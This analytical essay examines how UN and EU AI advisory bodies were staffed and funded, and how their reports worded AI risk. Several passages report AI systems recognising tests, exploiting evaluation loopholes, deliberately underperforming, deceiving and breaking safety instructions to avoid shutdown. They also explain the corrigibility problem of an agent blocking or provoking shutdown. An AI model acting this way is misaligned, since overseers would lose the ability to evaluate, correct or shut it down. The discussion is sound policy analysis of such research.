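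The envoy's staff had a stake in the proposal. They already worked on AI in the Secretariat, so they were obvious candidates to run the new office or become part of it. Markus Kummer's staff were in a similar position in 2005, when the internet governance group proposed the forum they later served.

The members also had good reasons of their own. Guterres had asked them to consider a new international agency, so they had to discuss institutions regardless of what the staff wanted. They found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had no part in any of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Many UN agencies worked on AI, but none had a mandate to cover all of it. The members argued that one office could support several new bodies more cheaply than several agencies could.

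They also declined to recommend the larger agency, because its supporters had not made the case for it and governments were reluctant to pay for it. This may not have been restraint. A separate agency would probably have had its own head and staff, so the envoy's office may have had more to gain from the smaller proposal.

The members' reasons are enough to explain the recommendation without staff pressure. Early drafts could show who first suggested it. Even if a member suggested it, the people advising on whether the Secretariat needed another office already worked for the Secretariat.

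### What governments adopted

In September 2024 governments agreed to create the scientific panel and the dialogue, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for both. Governments accepted less than the advisory body had proposed. The dialogue meets once a year instead of twice. The panel must produce an annual report and may add briefs on particular subjects, but it does not have to produce the proposed quarterly digests. Governments did not create an AI office in the resolution, but asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources and mandates".

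By then the envoy's office had become the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, still under Gill. Whether it should run the panel's secretariat was open to negotiation. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* dates the first full draft of the resolution to 19 March 2025. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, that draft named three sources of staff, which were the digital office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency).

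The blog post *Major Step Forward in Global AI Governance* (Timcke 2025) says that the digital office prepared this draft, but does not explain how its author knew. If the claim is true, the office proposed itself for the job. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain were leading the negotiations and issued the draft, but officials often help ambassadors with drafting, so the office could still have prepared it.

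CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the second revision, of 4 June, no longer included any of the three names. The third revision (United Nations, 2025) added a reference to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which ITU and UNESCO lead, and this reference is in the final resolution.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the digital office and preferred to draw on the wider working group. They wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics, and to stay out of the panel's procedures and the content of its reports. He blames the dispute on competition between UN agencies for scarce donor money, which leads them to fight over mandates and lobby governments. Oweke took part in these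 negotiations, so others may remember them differently, but the successive drafts fit his account.

At a press briefing in February 2026, Guterres said that the digital office, ITU and UNESCO would supply the secretariat and that Gill would coordinate it, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings. The first draft had named the same three bodies. Governments had deleted the names without ruling anyone out, and had left the choice to the Secretary-General, to whom Gill reports.

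This arrangement also looks much like the AI office that governments had not created. The advisory body had suggested staffing that office with people on loan from ITU, UNESCO, the UN human rights office and the United Nations University, among others. All four have supplied staff to the panel.

### Three months to write a report

The same three bodies also helped select the panel, so staff once again helped choose the people they would work for. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. He then recommended forty names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The resolution bars UN employees from membership, so Gill could not be a member this time.

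Members of the scientific panel are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. They first met in March and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for the first global dialogue in Geneva. They met once in person, for three days, and more than sixty times online. That is nearly one meeting every working day for three months, so few people with other jobs can have attended them all.

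Governments had not agreed on rules of procedure for the panel, Oweke explains, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs had to write them. He adds that most members did not know how the UN worked. Staff who did know were in a strong position to suggest how the panel should proceed, even if they did not work on its findings.

The United Nations names 21 people in the secretariat in an annex to the report, whereas the advisory body's annexes had no such list.

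| Job | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Amandeep Singh Gill | Digital office |
| Coordination and support | 3 | Digital office |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | Digital office |
| Communications | 3 | Digital office |
| Editing and drafting support | Jiaee Cheong, Kevin Kohler and Max Springer | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), UN Department of Peace Operations (1) |

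"Editing and drafting support" could mean anything from correcting grammar to writing chapters. The report's list of references contains one paper on medical translation three times and the 2026 AI safety report twice, which suggests that several people or groups wrote separate sections and that someone merged them in a hurry. The passages on the unreliability of AI-written text and on the abuse of children cite work by two members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Sonia Livingstone. Members probably supplied much of the specialist material, although a drafter might also have turned to the members' publications first.

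None of this shows who wrote the executive summary. The members take responsibility for the whole text and say that they had "full discretion" over its content. Governments do not approve the report, although they do approve the IPCC's summaries. Governments hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year and can give their views.

### Whom the drafters answer to

According to a footnote to the staff list, the three drafters report to the panel on the content and language of what they write, and to the United Nations University, a UN research body, on administrative matters. They are also part of the secretariat, which Gill coordinates, and must comply with its coordination requirements and timetable and share what they produce.

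The arrangement gives drafters some protection. An official in the digital office who dislikes a sentence about the weakness of existing regulation, for example, has no authority to make the drafter change it, and neither does the university. A drafter under pressure can refer the matter to the co-chairs and cite a published rule. The substitute appeal system at the World Trade Organization separates substance from administration in a similar way.

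The rule is less useful against forms of influence other than orders. The secretariat sees the drafts and can comment on them. It also manages the timetable, which affects how much time members get to read each chapter. The university presumably handles the drafters' contracts, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. The rule also does not limit the drafters' own influence over the wording of the first draft.

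The panel is also an awkward supervisor, because its forty members cannot all give instructions. If two members disagree, the drafter needs to know whether to follow a co-chair, the leader of a working group or the majority, and the footnote does not specify which.

It also applies only to the drafters. No published rule frees the nine rapporteurs from their agencies' instructions on matters of substance, so a rapporteur from UNESCO could presumably still get instructions from a manager there. Members, by contrast, have formally promised, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source.

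### Rapporteurs with programmes of their own

The annex does not describe what the rapporteurs did. Rapporteurs usually have to separate the conclusions of a discussion from the asides. This report had nine rapporteurs and seven subject areas, so each area may have had at least one.

Staff from UNESCO, ITU and the UN human rights office could have added a good deal. UNESCO helps governments assess how ready they are for AI, and its staff know where ministries lack people or data. ITU works on technical standards, and the human rights office can tell panel members when a harm they describe already has a legal name. Most of the members are researchers, and many would not know these things.

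The same officials could also have favoured their employers' work without intending to. ITU runs the AI for Good summit, and UNESCO has its own recommendation on the ethics of AI. An official who has spent years on such a programme will naturally think of it when asked for an example.

The evidence of bias towards UN agencies is mixed. The report lists AI for Good among the places where companies, governments and scientists already talk to one another, and it cites several UNESCO publications. Both are easy to justify, since the list also includes many venues that the UN does not run, and UNESCO publishes a lot on AI in education. Three of the nine rapporteurs were UNESCO officials, yet critics complain that the report did not build on UNESCO's recommendation, which is some evidence against a strong bias in the agency's favour.

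The report says that the existing meetings are too piecemeal and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a continuous dialogue. This comes close to a recommendation from a panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the platform would mean more work for the organisation that employs the staff. But governments had already created a yearly UN dialogue, and members from countries with no seat at the other meetings had their own reasons to want one, so the sentence could have come from either the staff or the members.

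### The same people in several bodies

Gill was involved in this work before either AI body existed. In 2018 and 2019 he and Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, led the secretariat of the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Marina Kaljurand, then chair of the cyber commission, was a member of the panel. The Secretary-General followed the panel's report with a "roadmap" in 2020 that proposed both the technology envoy and an advisory body on AI. Gill became envoy in 2022, served on the advisory body, and now coordinates the staff of the scientific panel that the advisory body recommended. He was also the UN's nominee on the group that reviewed the first editions of the AI safety report.

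Gill's career may reflect his influence, or just a small field in which the UN keeps turning to the same experienced official. He has seen each proposal through to the next stage, while the members have changed. None of the advisory body's 39 members sits on the scientific panel.

The scientific panel's report reuses at least one passage from the advisory body's report. In the original, the advisory body's members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with their report, where "unilateral" is probably a mistake for "unanimous". The panel's report has the same phrase, and the sentence before it is also nearly identical. The two bodies had no members in common, so the staff most likely reused the passage, although a panel member could have copied it from the published report. The passage is a standard legal disclaimer, and its reuse does not show that any findings were carried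 over in the same way.

Some members of the advisory body also worked on other AI reports. Schaake became a senior adviser to the AI safety report, and Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez later joined the drafting committee of the commission on military AI.

The scientific panel overlaps more with the AI safety report. Apart from Bengio, at least four of the panel's forty members had worked on that report. Hoda Heidari helped write early editions, Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee on the reviewing group. Mila, Bengio's institute, says "several members of the Mila community" contributed to the UN report. It does not name them, and nobody from Mila is on the UN's staff list. They may have been outside experts, whom the panel can consult informally, or people who helped Bengio with his share of the work.

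The panel's members also used the safety report's idea of an "evidence dilemma" and cited the report. The overlap saves time, which mattered because the panel had three months to write. But a government that finds the same claim in both reports should not treat them as independent confirmations.

### Donors and disclosure

Because governments gave the panel no new budget, it depends on donations. The report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without whom the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". All but Spain had also supported the advisory body. The three governments have policies on AI, the subject they are paying the panel to study, but nothing published suggests that any donor asked for a change to the report.

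In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object that the UN published the donors' names without the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and help in kind. The General Assembly had said that contributions should be public, and a list of names barely complies. Tucker and colleagues also found no declarations of interest by individual members. The General Assembly required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they were nominated and to keep doing so after appointment, but it did not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Declarations matter because, by Oweke's count, four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology companies.

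Tucker and colleagues want the panel's scientific work clearly separated from its secretariat, since the digital office has its own policy aims. Gill's role in publicising the report gives their argument some support. In a press release (United Nations, 2026), he said that the report had put the unequal effects of AI on the record, "independently verified", but the panel had reviewed existing research, which is not the same as verifying it. As head of staff, he went beyond logistics by promoting the findings in his own words, although Kummer and others did this too.

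Tucker and colleagues do not mention the footnote on the drafters, which already provides part of the separation they ask for. Extending it to the rapporteurs would be an easy next step. Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to publish records of its deliberations and its replies to comments. Readers would learn more about the staff's influence from these than from a list of donors. Virginia Dignum, a co-author, was a member of the advisory body that proposed the panel, and the magazine that published the article has received money from Omidyar. Both disclosures appear below the article.

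The members plan briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether rules on AI work. Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. They are also shorter and quicker to produce, so a single drafter could have more influence over each brief. The next annual report is due in time for the second global dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Governments may then reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a wider review of UN digital policy, so the staff will help write a report that could affect whether their jobs continue.

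## How AI risk and alignment were worded in the final texts

Finding out which warnings survived into a final report requires comparing texts, because staff lists show only who could have influenced it. The easiest case to follow is the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), because two drafts and a final version of its ethics guidelines became public and people on different sides have described the arguments over them.

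The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and asked it for voluntary guidelines for people who develop or use AI. In his slides, Thomas Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher in the group, counted 52 members, with 23 from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives a view from the staff. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission but writes in her own name. The members had six months for a first draft and three more to revise it, a timetable that many of them criticised.

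### From red lines to concerns

A draft that leaked in 2018 contained "Red Lines for the application of AI", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a blog post by Freshfields, a law firm that had attended AI HLEG's workshops. These were uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, used the term "critical concerns" instead. It listed identifying people without consent, AI systems that pass for human, scoring citizens, and weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The members admitted that they "did not reach agreement" on how far these uses raised concerns, and asked the public for comments.

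The softening was uneven. In the chapter on fundamental rights, the December draft still says that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". Five pages later, it describes scoring by public authorities as a danger "especially" when the scoring is disproportionate or violates fundamental rights. Different people may have written the two passages, or whoever toned down the second may have overlooked the first.

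For *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members. Metzinger told them that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had been in charge of defining the red lines. He said they held several workshops and drew up a list, and that industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl agree, but both wanted stricter guidelines. The company members were also divided, since Bergmann had helped to draw up the list.

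Smuha points out that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the rest. Consensus does stop members from adding text that others oppose, but it protects much less against deletion, as the UN cyber negotiations showed. The group's rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but by Klöver and Fanta's count, companies and their lobby associations held 26 of the 52 seats.

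The final guidelines of April 2019 contained some absolute limits, so Metzinger overstated his case when he complained to the journalists that they had no non-negotiable principles at all. In a passage Smuha quotes, certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and "cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the AI system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged in his slides, three weeks before publication, that such situations can arise.

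The list of forbidden uses in the leaked draft is missing from the final text. A company could have checked that list to see whether it included its product. Under the final text, a company with an interest in the answer has to decide for itself whether a trade-off is acceptable.

Part of the change also has a more innocent explanation. Smuha says the group added the section on trade-offs because commenters had asked what to do when two principles conflict. The group returned to the critical concerns in its June 2019 policy recommendations and called on the Commission to explore binding rules for them. A ban arguably belongs in advice to lawmakers rather than in a voluntary guide for engineers.

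### Long-term risks

The December draft had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", which the members described as "highly controversial". It gave three examples: AI systems with conscious experience, AI systems that act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI means a machine that could learn any intellectual task a person can. The members wrote that such developments might be very unlikely but could in some cases do very great harm, so it was worth spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

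The warning about alignment, in a footnote, was that a self-improving AGI "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same as it changed. There was a warning in another footnote that conscious machines could suffer on a large scale. That footnote was probably Metzinger's idea, since his slides list artificial consciousness among the issues the group had left unsolved.

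Klöver and Fanta report that this section was cut from the final version, apart from a hint in a footnote. The guidelines do keep a short paragraph calling for regular assessment of long-term concerns, but they give examples only in the footnote and omit the explanation of how alignment could fail. According to the footnote, as quoted in the journalists' translated article, "some of us" regard strong AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic". The December draft had recorded a disagreement without suggesting which side was larger. The final wording suggests that more members were sceptical, but gives no numbers.

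Industry does not seem to have been the main opponent of including these concerns. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. The article doesn't include a response from either of them. Smuha remembers the dispute as the fiercest of all and says it lasted until the final hour of the final meeting. Nearly everyone accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but members disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. Their positions often had nothing to do with whether they came from a company, a university or a campaign group.

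Metzinger's complaint about industry therefore explains the loss of the red lines better than the loss of the long-term section. His account and Smuha's also contradict each other less than they seem to, because Smuha mentions AGI but not the red lines when discussing dividing lines.

Metzinger was still trying to add text to the guidelines towards the end. Haggstrom (2019) says in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he helped Metzinger with some passages, none of which reached the final version. If those passages never entered a draft, a comparison of drafts would miss them.

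Comments from the public consultation could have supported either side. The consultation had received more than 500 when it closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, found the draft's tone too negative and warned the group not to "encourage alarmists to delay progress". Smuha says other commenters found the same draft too optimistic, and that opinion on AGI was as divided outside the group as inside it.

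Comments had a clearer effect when they didn't contradict one another. Some people objected that only people, not machines, can be trusted. Metzinger agreed, and called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. The group kept the phrase "trustworthy AI" but added a paragraph explaining that it also applied to the people and processes around a system.

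### The AI reports of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, loss of control had moved from a disputed footnote to the summaries of international reports. The table compares the European texts with the last two full editions of the International AI Safety Report and with the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

| Text | Loss of control | Alignment | Present harms | Unequal access | Certainty about loss of control | Disagreement about it |
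|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft, 2018 | Body and note | Note | Summary and body | Body | Probability perhaps very low, harm perhaps very high | Stated in the body |
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Brief mention and note | Explanation removed | Summary and body | Body | "Many" consider it unrealistic | Stated in a note |
| AI safety report, 2025 | Summary and own section | Body | Summary and several sections | Summary and own section | Experts' views range from implausible to likely | Stated in the summary |
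| AI safety report, 2026 | Summary and own section | Body | Summary and fewer sections | Brief mentions | Current systems cannot cause it, but are improving | Stated in the body |
| UN panel, 2026 | Summary and body | Body | Summary and body | Summary and body | The risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain autonomy | General disclaimer only |

The two editions of the safety report differ more in scope than in their view of loss of control. In both, the writers thought existing AI systems were not capable of causing it. In 2026 they added that systems were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. Bengio and colleagues also reported, with more evidence than in the previous edition, that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They concluded cautiously that dangerous abilities "could go undetected before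 deployment".

The 2026 edition mentions that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The strongest statement on unequal access is in a foreword by an Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who links safety to fair access to data and computing power. A foreword lets a government stress its priorities under its own name without asking the writers to change their text.

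The UN panel gives access much more space. Three of its eight main findings are about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries or the gap between those countries and the rest. In the part of the summary on risk, the panel begins with harms that are already happening, such as AI-generated images of child abuse and deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users, then moves on to possible catastrophes after the words "Looking ahead".

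One claim about access became broader as it passed from one UN body to the next. In the advisory body's report, 118 countries were missing from seven particular initiatives. The panel writes, without limiting the claim to those initiatives, that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", and attributes this to the UN's trade and development agency. Taken literally, the panel's version is doubtful, since every UN member state could take part in the negotiations that created the panel.

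The panel's members don't use the word "alignment" in their summary. In the body they use it for behaviour that "diverges from human goals and values", citing the 2026 safety report for this definition. They group bias, deception, flattery and loss of control under it. Elsewhere they write of aligning companies' decisions with the public interest. A broad definition helps people with different worries agree on a text. But it also puts a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear in the same list as an AI system that nobody can switch off, although the second is far less certain and would be far worse.

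The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Its members report that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by an order of magnitude and that experts dispute how much AI contributed to interference in recent elections, but they describe no such division over loss of control. Forty researchers are unlikely to all agree on it, and the general disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point does not show where they differ.

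### "Lacking" or "underdeveloped"

In its executive summary, the panel states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". The summary has no references, so readers have to look for the evidence in the body of the report.

The closest match is in the governance section, near the end of the report, where the panel writes that such methods "remain underdeveloped". The two versions are compatible, because immature methods are not yet reliable. But a minister who reads only the summary could conclude that no methods exist, while one who reads the governance section would expect to find some that need more work.

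The only source for the sentence in the body is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three co-authors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, published it. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* examines whether someone could design an idealised agent, which always chooses whatever best serves its goals, to stop when a person presses a button.

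A simplified example shows why this is hard. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and some number of points for shutting down when someone presses a button. If shutting down earns less than 10, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it earns more, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening someone. At exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and his colleagues examined several more sophisticated designs and found none that met all their requirements.

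The paper is a sensible source for the claim that control is a hard problem and was unsolved in 2015, but it cannot show what methods existed in 2026. It is a theoretical paper about an idealised agent and predates the systems the panel was assessing.

Other parts of the panel's report offer more relevant evidence, though some of it has gaps too:

- The section on AI agents says that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control, because it does not reliably catch systems that hide their abilities or intentions. That paragraph has no reference.
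- The section on security calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem.
- The section on measurement cites two papers from 2025, one on models that know when someone is testing them and one on models that deliberately do badly in tests. These matter because testing is one of the main ways to find out whether a method of control works.

The claim in the summary is therefore probably right, and the panel could have supported it much better than it did.

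In another passage the summary is more careful than the body, which counts against the suspicion that somebody strengthened it to alarm ministers. The summary says that AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down "in laboratory settings". In the body, the panel cites lying and cheating to avoid shutdown as evidence that deception matters for loss of control, without mentioning laboratories. The governance section also points to the wrong section for the discussion of evaluation, which suggests that someone moved or renumbered sections late on. Several writers and a rushed merger would explain all of these inconsistencies without anyone having intended them.

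The panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the economy, the labour market and the misuse of biology by terrorists. Loss of control is not on the list, but the entries are only examples, so the omission may mean nothing. Still, the panel makes a firm statement about methods of control without estimating how likely a loss of control is.

### Five possible explanations

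A text can change because of the body's mandate, its members, its staff, comments from governments or industry, or new evidence. The table shows how well each explains the main differences.

| Difference | Mandate | Members | Staff drafting | Outside comment | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: red lines became concerns | Did not change | Likely | No direct evidence | Public comments came too late for the first step | None cited |
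| EU: long-term risks cut back | Did not change | Likely | No direct evidence | Divided | None cited |
| Safety report: narrower scope in 2026 | Allowed it but did not require it | Possible | Possible | Likely, but from unnamed people | Unlikely |
| Loss of control: EU note in 2019, UN summary in 2026 | Contributed | Likely | Unknown | Unknown | Likely |
| UN panel firmer than the 2026 safety report | Does not explain it | Possible | Possible | Unknown | Little sign of it |
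| UN panel: "lacking" and "underdeveloped" | Ruled out | Possible | Plausible | Unknown | Ruled out |

The European case is the clearest because the group kept one mandate and largely the same members from the leaked draft to the final text, so neither can explain by itself why the wording changed. The group's composition does help to explain who won. The public consultation can't have caused the first change, from "red lines" to "critical concerns", because it opened only after that change had been made. Private lobbying or remarks at the workshops could have. Officials from EU governments had also met the group in October 2018, and nobody has published what they asked for.

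There is little evidence about the role of the Commission's staff. The December draft says they "facilitated the preparation of the Guidelines", and both accounts of the disputes are about members. But someone on the staff wrote one of those accounts, and she may have thought her own part too minor or too delicate to describe.

Bengio and colleagues justify the narrower scope of the 2026 safety report partly by citing the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. The declaration emphasised risks from the most advanced AI but also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy, so it would have supported the broader 2025 scope equally well. Their other reason, the creation of the UN panel, is better. New evidence is the weakest explanation for the change, because nobody had found that biased or intrusive AI had stopped being a problem.

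The evidence changed between 2019 and 2026. The experiments on models that recognise tests did not exist when the European group was arguing about AGI, but the paper on corrigibility was already four years old. New findings therefore explain the panel's warnings about deception better than they explain its sentence on methods of control. The terms had also changed. The European members argued over AGI, which did not exist, whereas the UN panel wrote mostly about AI agents that companies were already selling. Sceptics are much easier to persuade to sign a statement when it describes an existing product instead of making a prediction.

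Bengio had a leading role in both reports, so his opinions cannot fully explain why the panel's language is firmer. New evidence is not a convincing explanation either, because the papers the panel cites for its statements on control and deception date from 2015 to 2025, before the safety report came out in February 2026. The remaining possible explanations are the panel's other members, its three drafters, its nine rapporteurs and the three-month deadline. Nothing published shows which of these made the language firmer. Successive drafts of a single paragraph, with the names of the people who edited it, would probably show this.

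### Overstated or diluted?

People who think catastrophic risk gets too much attention can find support in these texts. The panel based a sentence about control in its summary on one old theoretical paper, and did not say that experts disagree about the danger. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tests in which researchers set out to provoke bad behaviour. A minister who worries about losing control of AI may also have less time for a welfare system that wrongly rejects claims.

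The evidence of dilution is strongest in Europe, where the drafts show what the group removed. In an op-ed quoted by Haggstrom, Metzinger wrote that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks "has been destroyed", though he also thought the guidelines were better than anything else in the world. The signs are less obvious in the UN report. It has no separate section on loss of control. Right after warning of "catastrophic outcomes", the panel gives the example of amateurs misusing AI, and its list of such misuse begins with fraud, which is serious but not catastrophic.

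This reflects an old disagreement about very unlikely disasters. The December draft argues that a small chance of enormous harm deserves attention, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths amounts to a million deaths on average. But the same draft says that nobody can calculate the probability of an event so rare that it may never have been observed. Without that probability, the expected harm can't be calculated either, and a sceptic can reasonably ask why an engineer's checklist should include such an event. Supporters can answer that an unknown probability is not zero, and that the draft mainly asks for research to reduce the uncertainty.

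The UN report's passages on loss of control are short and very firm, so the critics who want more space for the subject and those who want softer wording are both partly right. But with either change, governments would still not know how likely the panel thinks the danger is. The 2025 safety report came closer to providing that information by giving the range of expert opinion in its summary, where both camps could find their own view and see that others disagreed.
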